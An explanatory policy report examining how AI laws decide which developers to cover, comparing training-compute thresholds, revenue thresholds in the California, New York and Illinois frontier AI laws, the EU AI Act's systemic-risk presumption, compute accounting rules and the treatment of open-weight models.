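# Which AI Developers Count as Systemically Important, and Whether Open-Source Developers Should Be Covered

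## What it means for an AI developer to be systemically important

A systemically important AI developer is an organisation whose failure, or whose faulty model, would harm a great many people or organisations at once. The phrase comes from bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States let its regulators single out financial firms whose collapse could drag down others and supervise them more strictly. Governments that write laws for advanced AI now face a similar choice, because the organisations that train AI models range from university groups to some of the world's largest companies, and few lawmakers want the same rules for all of them.

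Which developers should such a law cover, and should the answer change when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, alter and run? Open release matters because models that anyone can download trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Models, weights and developers

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the model consists of layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, and when the network makes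 a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are a very long list of numbers. They capture what the model has learned (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), so anyone with a copy of them has, for most purposes, the model.

Before anyone can use a model, a host must run its weights. The host does this on its own servers and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface. The host is often the company that trained the model, but if the weights are public, it can be any cloud company with enough hardware. Others may modify the model first, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The result is called a derivative model.

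Several companies can therefore be involved in one product. Suppose a company trains a model and publishes the weights, a start-up fine-tunes it on court judgments and sells a drafting tool built on it, a cloud company hosts the tool, and a law firm uses it to write contracts. In ordinary speech, the developer is the company that did the original training. The European Union's AI Act uses a more exact term, "provider". Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever builds it, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it under its own brand, "whether for payment or free of charge". A developer that gives its model away can therefore still be a provider, but the model must be supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may leave out a hobbyist who uploads a model for fun. The start-up is a "downstream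 provider" because it integrates a model into its own system, and the law firm is a "deployer". The Act's list of operators has no separate entry for a host such as the cloud company.

### Open weights and open source

The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum because developers can release some parts of a model and withhold others. One developer may release the code that runs a model but not the weights, while another may release the weights with little documentation or under a restrictive licence.

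An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer may keep the training code and data secret and may forbid certain uses in the licence. An open-source model must have a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it, and its developer must also publish enough about the code and data to make those freedoms usable. Someone with only the weights can run and fine-tune a model, but cannot find out what data it was trained on or repeat the training.

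Meta's Llama models are open-weight. Meta offers the weights for download under its own licence but does not publish the training data. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is much closer to open source because Ai2 publishes the training data and code along with the weights. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) makes the same distinction. He classes Ai2, EleutherAI and Hugging Face as "mostly open" and nine other developers, including Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, as "mostly closed", although he says all twelve claim to offer open-source AI. Atkinson was Ai2's in-house lawyer until January 2025.

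The distinction matters a good deal for a legal exemption, which may depend on the licence or on what the developer discloses about its data. It matters less for the risk of misuse, because the same problems arise with both OLMo and Llama. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove safeguards more easily and run the model where no one monitors it.

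### Coverage thresholds and their errors

A law on AI developers has two parts that are easy to confuse: the coverage threshold, which determines which developers the law binds, and the duties those developers must meet. One example is a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of the US Congress. The threshold in its underlying framework, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or its yearly budget for AI research exceeds $1 billion. The duties in the bill include testing models for serious risks, publishing safety plans, protecting whistleblowers and reporting major incidents to the Department of Commerce.

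Legislators can change a law's coverage threshold and its duties independently. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But the three states impose different duties. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and Illinois adds independent audits. If a company objects to an audit, changing the audit requirement would address the objection more directly than moving the threshold.

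The threshold can apply to a model, a company or both. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Systemic importance fits most naturally with this approach because it describes an organisation and the people who rely on it.

How good a threshold is depends on the law's purpose. It is over-inclusive to the extent that it covers developers the law does not need to reach for that purpose, which puts costs on firms that pose little of the danger in question. It is under-inclusive to the extent that it misses developers the law does need to reach, which leaves the public exposed to that danger, perhaps with a false impression that someone is watching those firms.

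*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. The second condition would have covered capable models that better algorithms make it possible to train with less computation. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced the performance condition with a cost condition, so that a model was covered only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The cost condition excluded no models at the time, because any training run of that size cost more than $100 million, but it would have exempted more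 models as computation became cheaper. Adding an alternative condition reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion, and adding a cumulative condition does the reverse.

The final version also defined when modifying a model created a new covered model. Until 2027, fine-tuning a covered model created another one only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The start-up with its court judgments would have fallen far below these thresholds.

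### What makes a developer systemically important

In finance, a firm is called systemically important because of what its collapse would do to others. Kress (2019), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, defended the label as a tool for preventing disasters like the fall of the investment bank Bear Stearns. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a council of regulators, designate a nonbank company for supervision by the Federal Reserve. Dinwoodie (2024) observes that this power has had a controversial history. It is still in dispute. In March 2026, the council voted to propose new guidance on how it uses the power, which would largely restore its 2019 approach (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

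*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea of systemic risk behind these rules and cites a standard definition from the finance literature, "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". On this view, systemic importance depends on how the parts connect, so a bank can be systemically important even when it is in excellent health, and a badly run bank can fail with little consequence for anyone except its owners and customers.

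Applied to AI, the definition has three triggers. A developer can fail as a business, and its service stops. It can withdraw a model that customers still rely on. Or the model can turn out to be defective while the service keeps running as normal. The third has no close parallel in a bank's insolvency, and Hacker and colleagues describe how it would spread. If hundreds of applications run on the same language model and that model produces systematically biased outputs, then decisions in hiring, lending and content moderation all err in the same direction. If the applications ran on unrelated models, their errors would at least differ, and comparison with the better applications would reveal the worse ones.

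Whether a trigger causes widespread harm depends on the developer's scale, its models' reach and users' dependence on them. Scale is the size of the model or of the company. Reach is the number of people and organisations that use the model, including those who use it, often unknowingly, through someone else's product. Dependence is what users would lose if the model disappeared or proved faulty, given how fast they could replace it. A chatbot with 50 million casual users who could all switch to a rival within an hour has wide reach but creates little dependence.

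Open release may make a developer less important when the trigger is bankruptcy, but not when it is a defect. If the developer goes bankrupt, people who have downloaded the weights still have them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this among the benefits of open weights, which let security teams run models on their own infrastructure and rely less on a small number of closed providers. A company that serves its model only from its own servers can correct a defect for every customer in one update, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

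### Frontier status, "systemic risk" and dominance

People often use three other ideas in place of systemic importance. Each picks out a different set of developers, which is easiest to see with a developer that fits only one.

A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, whoever uses it. A new laboratory that has just trained the most capable model of the year, is still testing it, and has never sold anything would be at the frontier. But it would have no market share, and nobody outside would notice if it closed. Its model would also fall outside the EU AI Act's systemic-risk category for now, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The laboratory may still be dangerous, for instance if someone steals the model's weights, and that is a reason to regulate it as a frontier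 developer.

"Systemic risk" in the AI Act is narrower than systemic importance. The Act defines it as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. After considering several readings of "specific", Hacker and colleagues conclude, against their own preference, that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. A danger that is equally severe in old and new models therefore does not count, however severe it is. The Act puts capability first but takes some account of use, since its definition mentions reach and the European Commission can consider the number of users when it designates a model. A company that trained a model above that threshold two years ago, has since fallen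 behind its rivals and has only a handful of European customers fits this category and none of the others, at least until it rebuts the presumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" in another sense, to mean the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs.

Market dominance is a concept from competition law. A firm is dominant if it has enough power over a market to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing customers to rivals, and that market can be tiny. For example, a firm that sells nearly all the software for transcribing medieval handwriting dominates its market, even if its model is small and far from the frontier and its disappearance would disrupt only a few hundred archives for a year or so.

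A developer can be systemically important without being dominant or building frontier models. Suppose six suppliers of similar size serve a country's hospitals, each with a small model that drafts and files clinical notes. None is dominant, and their models are well below the frontier and the EU's presumption threshold. Yet each hospital has built its supplier's model into its records system and would need months to change it, so one bad update could corrupt notes in a sixth of the country's hospitals in the same week. Hacker and colleagues warn that a compute threshold may overlook smaller systems like these that are embedded in critical infrastructure.

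Current laws would mostly not cover it either. The EU's category starts from capability. The US state laws start from frontier models, and New York's applies to "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a category that also appears in a federal discussion draft described in Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. No known AI law uses "systemically important AI developer" as a legal category, though a little-noticed law somewhere may. The closest match is a think tank proposal, New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, which would let a council of US agency heads designate "Systemically Important Technology Institutions" and turn them into public utilities if they became insolvent. Its criteria are critical dependency, a lack of substitutes, interconnection with the financial system, and scale. For scale, it refers to "defined thresholds"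 of market value, users or computing capacity but gives no figures.

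## Scale of the model: training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most thresholds in laws on advanced AI are based on it. Legislators use compute as a proxy for how capable a model is, and capability as a proxy for how much harm it could do, with some error at each step.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A threshold is most useful if a developer can apply it before training ends. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) compares possible measures partly by when each becomes available. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. It can test the model's abilities only once the model exists, and it can count users only after release. If a law requires certain practices for handling training data, a developer that learns after release that the law covers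 it is too late to follow them for that model.

Compute is also a fair guide to ability, at least among models of the same kind. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall fairly predictably as compute and data grow. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these "scaling laws" suited regulators. They gave a rough forecast of what a training run would produce, and the largest runs needed so many scarce chips that only a few rich companies could attempt them. Toner and Fist add, in an early account of expert workshops on frontier AI rules, that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers.

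In principle, outsiders can check the training compute figure too. A company that rents out a data centre knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. A developer that owns its data centres is harder to check. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York to warn that a policy can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

### How to estimate it

Most of a language model's compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. A short formula gives a good approximation of the compute for this stage:

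C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word). D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and text used twice counts twice.

The 6 comes from the way a neural network learns. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

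Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations. At that rate, pre-training a model of this size passes 10^25 operations, the EU's line for presumed systemic risk, at about 34 trillion tokens, and 10^26, the line in the US state laws, at about 340 trillion. The first amount is realistic, since the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two models that trained on 36 trillion tokens. The second exceeds the world's stock of text, which is around 300 trillion tokens by one estimate that Caputo cites, so a developer could reach it only by repeating data or generating more.

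The formula uses active parameters because many recent models leave most of their parameters unused when processing each token. In a "mixture of experts" design, the parameters are divided into many separate blocks, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. For example, training a model with 490 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations if it uses only 49 billion parameters for each token. A dense model of the same total size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need about 10^26 operations on the same data.

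The sparse model can still store knowledge across all 490 billion parameters, so it is usually much stronger than a dense model with 49 billion, even though both take the same amount of compute to train. If its developer stopped at 15 trillion tokens, roughly what leading models used in early 2025 according to Caputo, training would take 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold. The design is now common. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) reports that other developers have adopted it after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

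The European Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, and the Commission recommends it only for dense models. For the sparse model above, it would give an answer ten times too high. The guidelines also include a method that multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Training one language model in the annex took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

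Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### The lines at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model above this threshold is probably general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models have the AI Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Developers use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

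*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, reports that an earlier draft put the line at 10^22 operations. The Commission raised it after concluding that its example models below 10^23 were university and non-profit research projects, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Exceeding the line only indicates that a model is general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech does not qualify, because it does one narrow task.

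The Act presumes systemic risk above the upper threshold, 10^25, which has more legal force than the lower one because the Act itself sets it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so the notice can be due before the model exists. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must still keep track of its total compute.

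South Korea uses the same 10^26 threshold as the three US states. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it earlier, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that California and New York, unlike the EU, have no explicit power to designate a model below the threshold.

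None of these figures appears to have changed in 2026, although the EU faces pressure to update its own. In February, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but gave low priority to the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

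The delay to the designation criteria gives the 10^25 threshold more influence than it was meant to have under the Act. Caputo had predicted something like this. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, but an office with limited staff needs to know where to look first, and the threshold is the only clear cut-off it has.

Recent counts of the models above each threshold are hard to find, partly because developers often keep their compute secret. Sexton cites the research institute Epoch AI, which counted at least 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025 and believed that only a handful had passed 10^26. He gives projections for 2030 of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26. Interpolating between 30 and 357 at a constant percentage growth rate gives around 55 models above 10^25 in October 2026, though this is no substitute for a count. "A handful" is too vague to support a similar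 estimate for 10^26.

Far more models exceed 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's annex describes eight small models, with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. Six are clearly above that threshold, one is roughly at it, and one is below it.

It is unlikely that 55 models fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. The Commission says the required level of capability will rise over time, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

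### What the number misses

The formula covers only pre-training. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes the model more likely to repeat the successful approaches. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from them takes another six. Suppose a developer pre-trains the 49-billion model on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 7.4 × 10^24 operations. It then has the model generate and learn from 10 trillion tokens of attempts, which adds 3.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.13 × 10^25, so the model crosses the EU's line only in the second stage.

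The Act's definition of cumulative compute is broad enough to include the second stage, so an accurate count would catch this model. A harder problem is that an operation in reinforcement learning does not add the same ability as one in pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can differ widely in what they can do, depending on how their developers divided it between the two stages. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'*, observed that reinforcement learning was already challenging the compute test months before the EU's rules on these models took effect.

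Caputo also asks what happens to these laws if pre-training stops being the main source of progress. His early 2025 essay relies partly on press reports that the largest pre-training runs had disappointed their developers, though he admits that others disputed those reports. But even if pre-training has not stalled, a threshold that treats all operations alike becomes less informative as soon as other methods also produce large gains.

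Training compute excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. A "reasoning" model may write thousands of tokens of working before answering, and it often does better on hard problems when allowed to write more. With 49 billion active parameters, 10,000 tokens of working take about 10^15 operations. That is tiny compared with 10^25, but it may determine whether the model solves the problem. A host can raise the limit from a hundred tokens to a hundred thousand without changing the model's training compute.

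Efficiency gains weaken the threshold more slowly. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that needed 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 2023 could then be matched in 2026 with only 2 × 10^24, far below the EU's line. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more developers exceed the line, some with mediocre models. A fixed threshold can therefore come to miss capable models while covering mediocre ones. The performance condition in the early version of SB 1047 addressed the first problem.

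Distillation is a quicker way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer has a large model, the teacher, answer many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and then trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the answers. The student acquires much of the teacher's ability on those tasks at a fraction of the cost. Meyers and colleagues argue that it is also likely to inherit the teacher's risks, even if its own compute is too low for the presumption to apply. Whether a threshold covers the student depends on whether the law counts the compute used to train the teacher.

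### What goes into the total

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count everything they spend on a project, including on teacher models and abandoned training attempts. For example, DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but according to the paper, this left out the cost of training R1, the more powerful model from which V3 learned. A compute threshold that left out such training would reward developers for moving work into the uncounted part of a project.

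The Commission's guidelines count the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data, unless the data is public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Failed experiments do not count if their only benefit was what the staff learned from them.

These differences can matter more than the choice of threshold. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It uses the teacher to write 5 trillion tokens of private training data, then trains a student with 49 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including those 5 trillion. It also spends 3 × 10^24 operations on failed experiments and 10^23 on safety tests. The table shows what counts towards the student's total.

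| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 5.9 × 10^24 | counts | counts |
| Generating the private data | 2 × 10^24 | counts | counts |
| Training the teacher | 2.4 × 10^25 | excluded | counts |
| Failed experiments | 3 × 10^24 | excluded | counts |
| Safety tests | 10^23 | excluded | excluded |
| **Total** | | **7.9 × 10^24** | **3.5 × 10^25** |

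The student is below the EU's line on the Commission's count and more than three times above it on the other.

The Commission's guidelines may still cover this student, because they treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model. Meyers and colleagues read this as including a student that the provider distils from its own teacher. On that reading, the student would be covered if the teacher was. It is less clear whether this holds when the student has had a large pre-training run of its own, as in this example. The rule does not apply if a different company distils the student. That company may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, which may be one practical reason for not counting the teacher's compute.

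The Commission has a stricter rule for models built on published weights than Casper and colleagues propose. Under its guidelines, the compute used to train the existing weights should count. If a company downloads an open-weight model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and trains it further with 3 × 10^24 of its own, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would count only the company's own 3 × 10^24. They reason that the history of open models is often impossible to trace, and that anyone can already use what those models offer.

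They see an obvious way to abuse this exemption. A developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and continue training with the count reset to zero. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began.

Developers have reason to look for such gaps. Toner and Fist compare the problem to the US rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Casper and colleagues similarly criticise the accounting guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because the guidelines exclude discarded training branches. Their remedies include itemised reports that a regulator can audit. They also propose a separate threshold for cost, since a developer can save compute by spending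 more money, for example by replacing machine-generated data with human writing.

The exclusion for safety tests in the table has a different purpose, which is to avoid giving developers just below the compute threshold a reason to skip tests. Casper and colleagues limit their exemption to work that reduces risks to society without improving the model's abilities. They want developers to justify each claim, since a company could easily describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

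### Compute as a first filter

The California report concludes that thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone". Bommasani and colleagues list most of the problems above and add that models for text, images and other kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, so compute figures are not comparable across them. They also object that compute does not measure how people distribute and use a model. This is the most serious gap for judging systemic importance, as the earlier example of the six hospital suppliers showed.

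The report nevertheless accepts that compute may work well as an inexpensive initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. This is a good answer to the charge of over-inclusion, because a closer look can clear an old and unremarkable model, leaving its provider with only some paperwork. It does less to address under-inclusion, because nobody examines a model that the filter misses. A compute filter therefore needs either a low threshold or a second way to bring in models that fall below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, at least in law.

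Meyers and colleagues also doubt that the EU's compute threshold works only as a filter. A provider that crosses it must notify the Commission, and under the Act, rebuttals should succeed only "exceptionally", so the threshold alone decides most cases. They think the threshold was useful for getting the system started but should matter less as the EU's AI Office gains experience, because there will probably be few enough providers near the frontier to assess individually. The research was supported by organisations including Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in how the EU sets the threshold, but this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

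The case against using training compute is strongest for duties that begin at release or later, when a regulator can look at test results and user numbers. Neither exists while a model is still in training. If a law is to require anything of the developer at that stage, such as protecting the unfinished weights from theft, planned training compute is still the most practical starting point for deciding who is covered.

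## Scale of the developer: revenue and research spending

Entity-based regulation applies to a company based on its revenue, research budget or staff, rather than to a model based on its training compute, and sets rules for how the company behaves as a whole. The US state laws on frontier AI combine the two approaches, using training compute to determine whether the law applies to a developer and revenue to determine how much the developer must do.

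### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan defend entity-based regulation only for the most advanced systems. They estimate that five to ten US firms build such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each.

Their argument starts from the claim that much of the danger comes from a company's conduct rather than any single model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems. Rules about the properties of models would not prevent either. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. If a developer has a very capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a much weaker model that knows some, tests on each model alone could miss what someone could do with both.

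Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with medicines and banking. A manufacturer can do little to make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. They think a widely used AI service is more like the bank, since attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer has to keep watching it. The bank comparison fits open-weight models less well because the developer no longer runs the service once people have downloaded the weights. In that respect, the model resembles the drug. The developer's conduct before release, including its testing and security, still matters as much as it does for a closed model.

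The next premise is that models change too quickly to be a good basis for a law. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A law that attaches duties to each new model also has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune and combine their existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids the need for that definition by having a developer report on all its models regularly, and also whenever it makes a major decision likely to increase their abilities substantially.

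The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, which is a reason to expect a threshold for companies to need less frequent revision, but the companies' finances can change quickly. R&D World reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company expected $10.9 billion in the second. If other developers grow at a similar rate, a threshold fixed in dollars will soon cover many more of them.

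The last premise is about cost. A high threshold spares start-ups the expense of compliance and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan say less about whether large developers can afford the duties, but their proposal assumes that they can. This is reasonable for publishing documents or paying for a yearly audit, but less safe for more expensive duties, because a developer with high revenue may make little or no profit. Anthropic, for example, expected the second quarter of 2026 to be its first profitable one, with an operating profit of about $559 million.

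A threshold based on spending also gives developers no reason to avoid testing their models for dangerous abilities. If a law instead applied only to developers whose models had shown such abilities, a developer could avoid the law by not testing for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a spending threshold that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Counting planned spending would cover a well-funded newcomer before its first model exists.

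### The objection from California's expert group

Bommasani and colleagues, in a report requested by California's governor, seem to take the opposite view. They call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", partly because a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model, as DeepSeek did. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by some conventional measures, such as head count. Their other reason is that a size threshold can cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI, since company-wide figures do not show how much of the business involves AI.

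Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold is based on spending on advanced AI research, which is a less generic measure than head count or total revenue. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales and a small AI team would fall far below it. Their proposal therefore already addresses the objection about companies in other industries, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks.

The two papers conflict over small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to that. They reply that frontier firms would still need special supervision. That is probably right, but it is no reason to leave out a small developer whose model is just as dangerous.

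Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, though they ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree, worrying that such thresholds would discourage developers from testing. A regulator could reduce this problem by running the tests itself, but it would first need another rule to decide whose models to test.

The most useful principle in the California report is that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. Revenue or head count may suit a law meant to protect start-ups, but legislators worried about large-scale disruption should look at how widely people use a model. On this principle, revenue is a good measure of which developers can pay for an audit, but it does not reliably show whose failure would do the most harm. It is better suited to setting how heavy a developer's duties should be than to deciding whether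 a developer has any.

### The three state laws

California's law mostly uses revenue in this way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, cites the expert group's report with approval but adopts total revenue, one of the generic measures the group warned about. It avoids part of the problem by putting a compute condition first. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold, which excludes the supermarket chain. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

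An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. The revenue does not have to come from AI. If a car maker with $30 billion in sales owns an AI laboratory that earns $40 million, the laboratory counts as large as soon as it starts to train a frontier model. If the car maker holds a minority stake that gives it no control, its sales do not count. The definition does not set the percentage of shares that amounts to control.

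The reference year delays coverage. A start-up that earned $60 million in 2026 and earns $3 billion in 2027 stays below the revenue threshold until January 2028. By then, people may have relied on its model for more than a year.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has some duties under SB 53. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who disclose a serious danger to the authorities. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly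 send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The penalty clause widens the gap between the two groups because it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident would break the law without risking that fine, although its employees could still sue over retaliation.

New York originally defined large developers by compute but then switched to California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches SB 53 on affiliates, the reference year and the $500 million figure. Duties below the threshold are similar in the two states, but New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and has no counterpart to SB 53's ban on retaliating against safety staff.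 For developers above the threshold, New York adds a ban on developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years, and made a required payment (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

Revenue alone does not bring a company under the New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A cloud company could therefore earn billions of dollars from running other firms' models, have thousands of businesses relying on it, and have no duties under the law.

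Illinois uses the same definition in SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Like the other two states, it reserves its more demanding duties for large frontier developers. The disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027 and the framework and audit duties in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. The shared definition should make compliance easier, but it is weak evidence that $500 million is the right figure, because New York changed its definition to match California's.

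From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions. The stated aim is for the large category to cover "well-resourced" frontier developers. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. It can only recommend changes, and making them would require a new law. The California Legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

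### Proposals for a federal law

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the federal discussion draft, uses the same category of large frontier developer and the same $500 million threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence to release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve.

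Hashim and colleagues compare the three by the powers each would create, and give no size condition for any. Given these powers, a mistake in the threshold would do far more harm than it does under the state laws. A small developer covered unnecessarily by SB 53 has to publish a page of basic facts about its model and report any serious incident. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff could test each of that developer's models before anyone used it. Congress therefore cannot assume that a threshold that works for California would also work for a licensing system.

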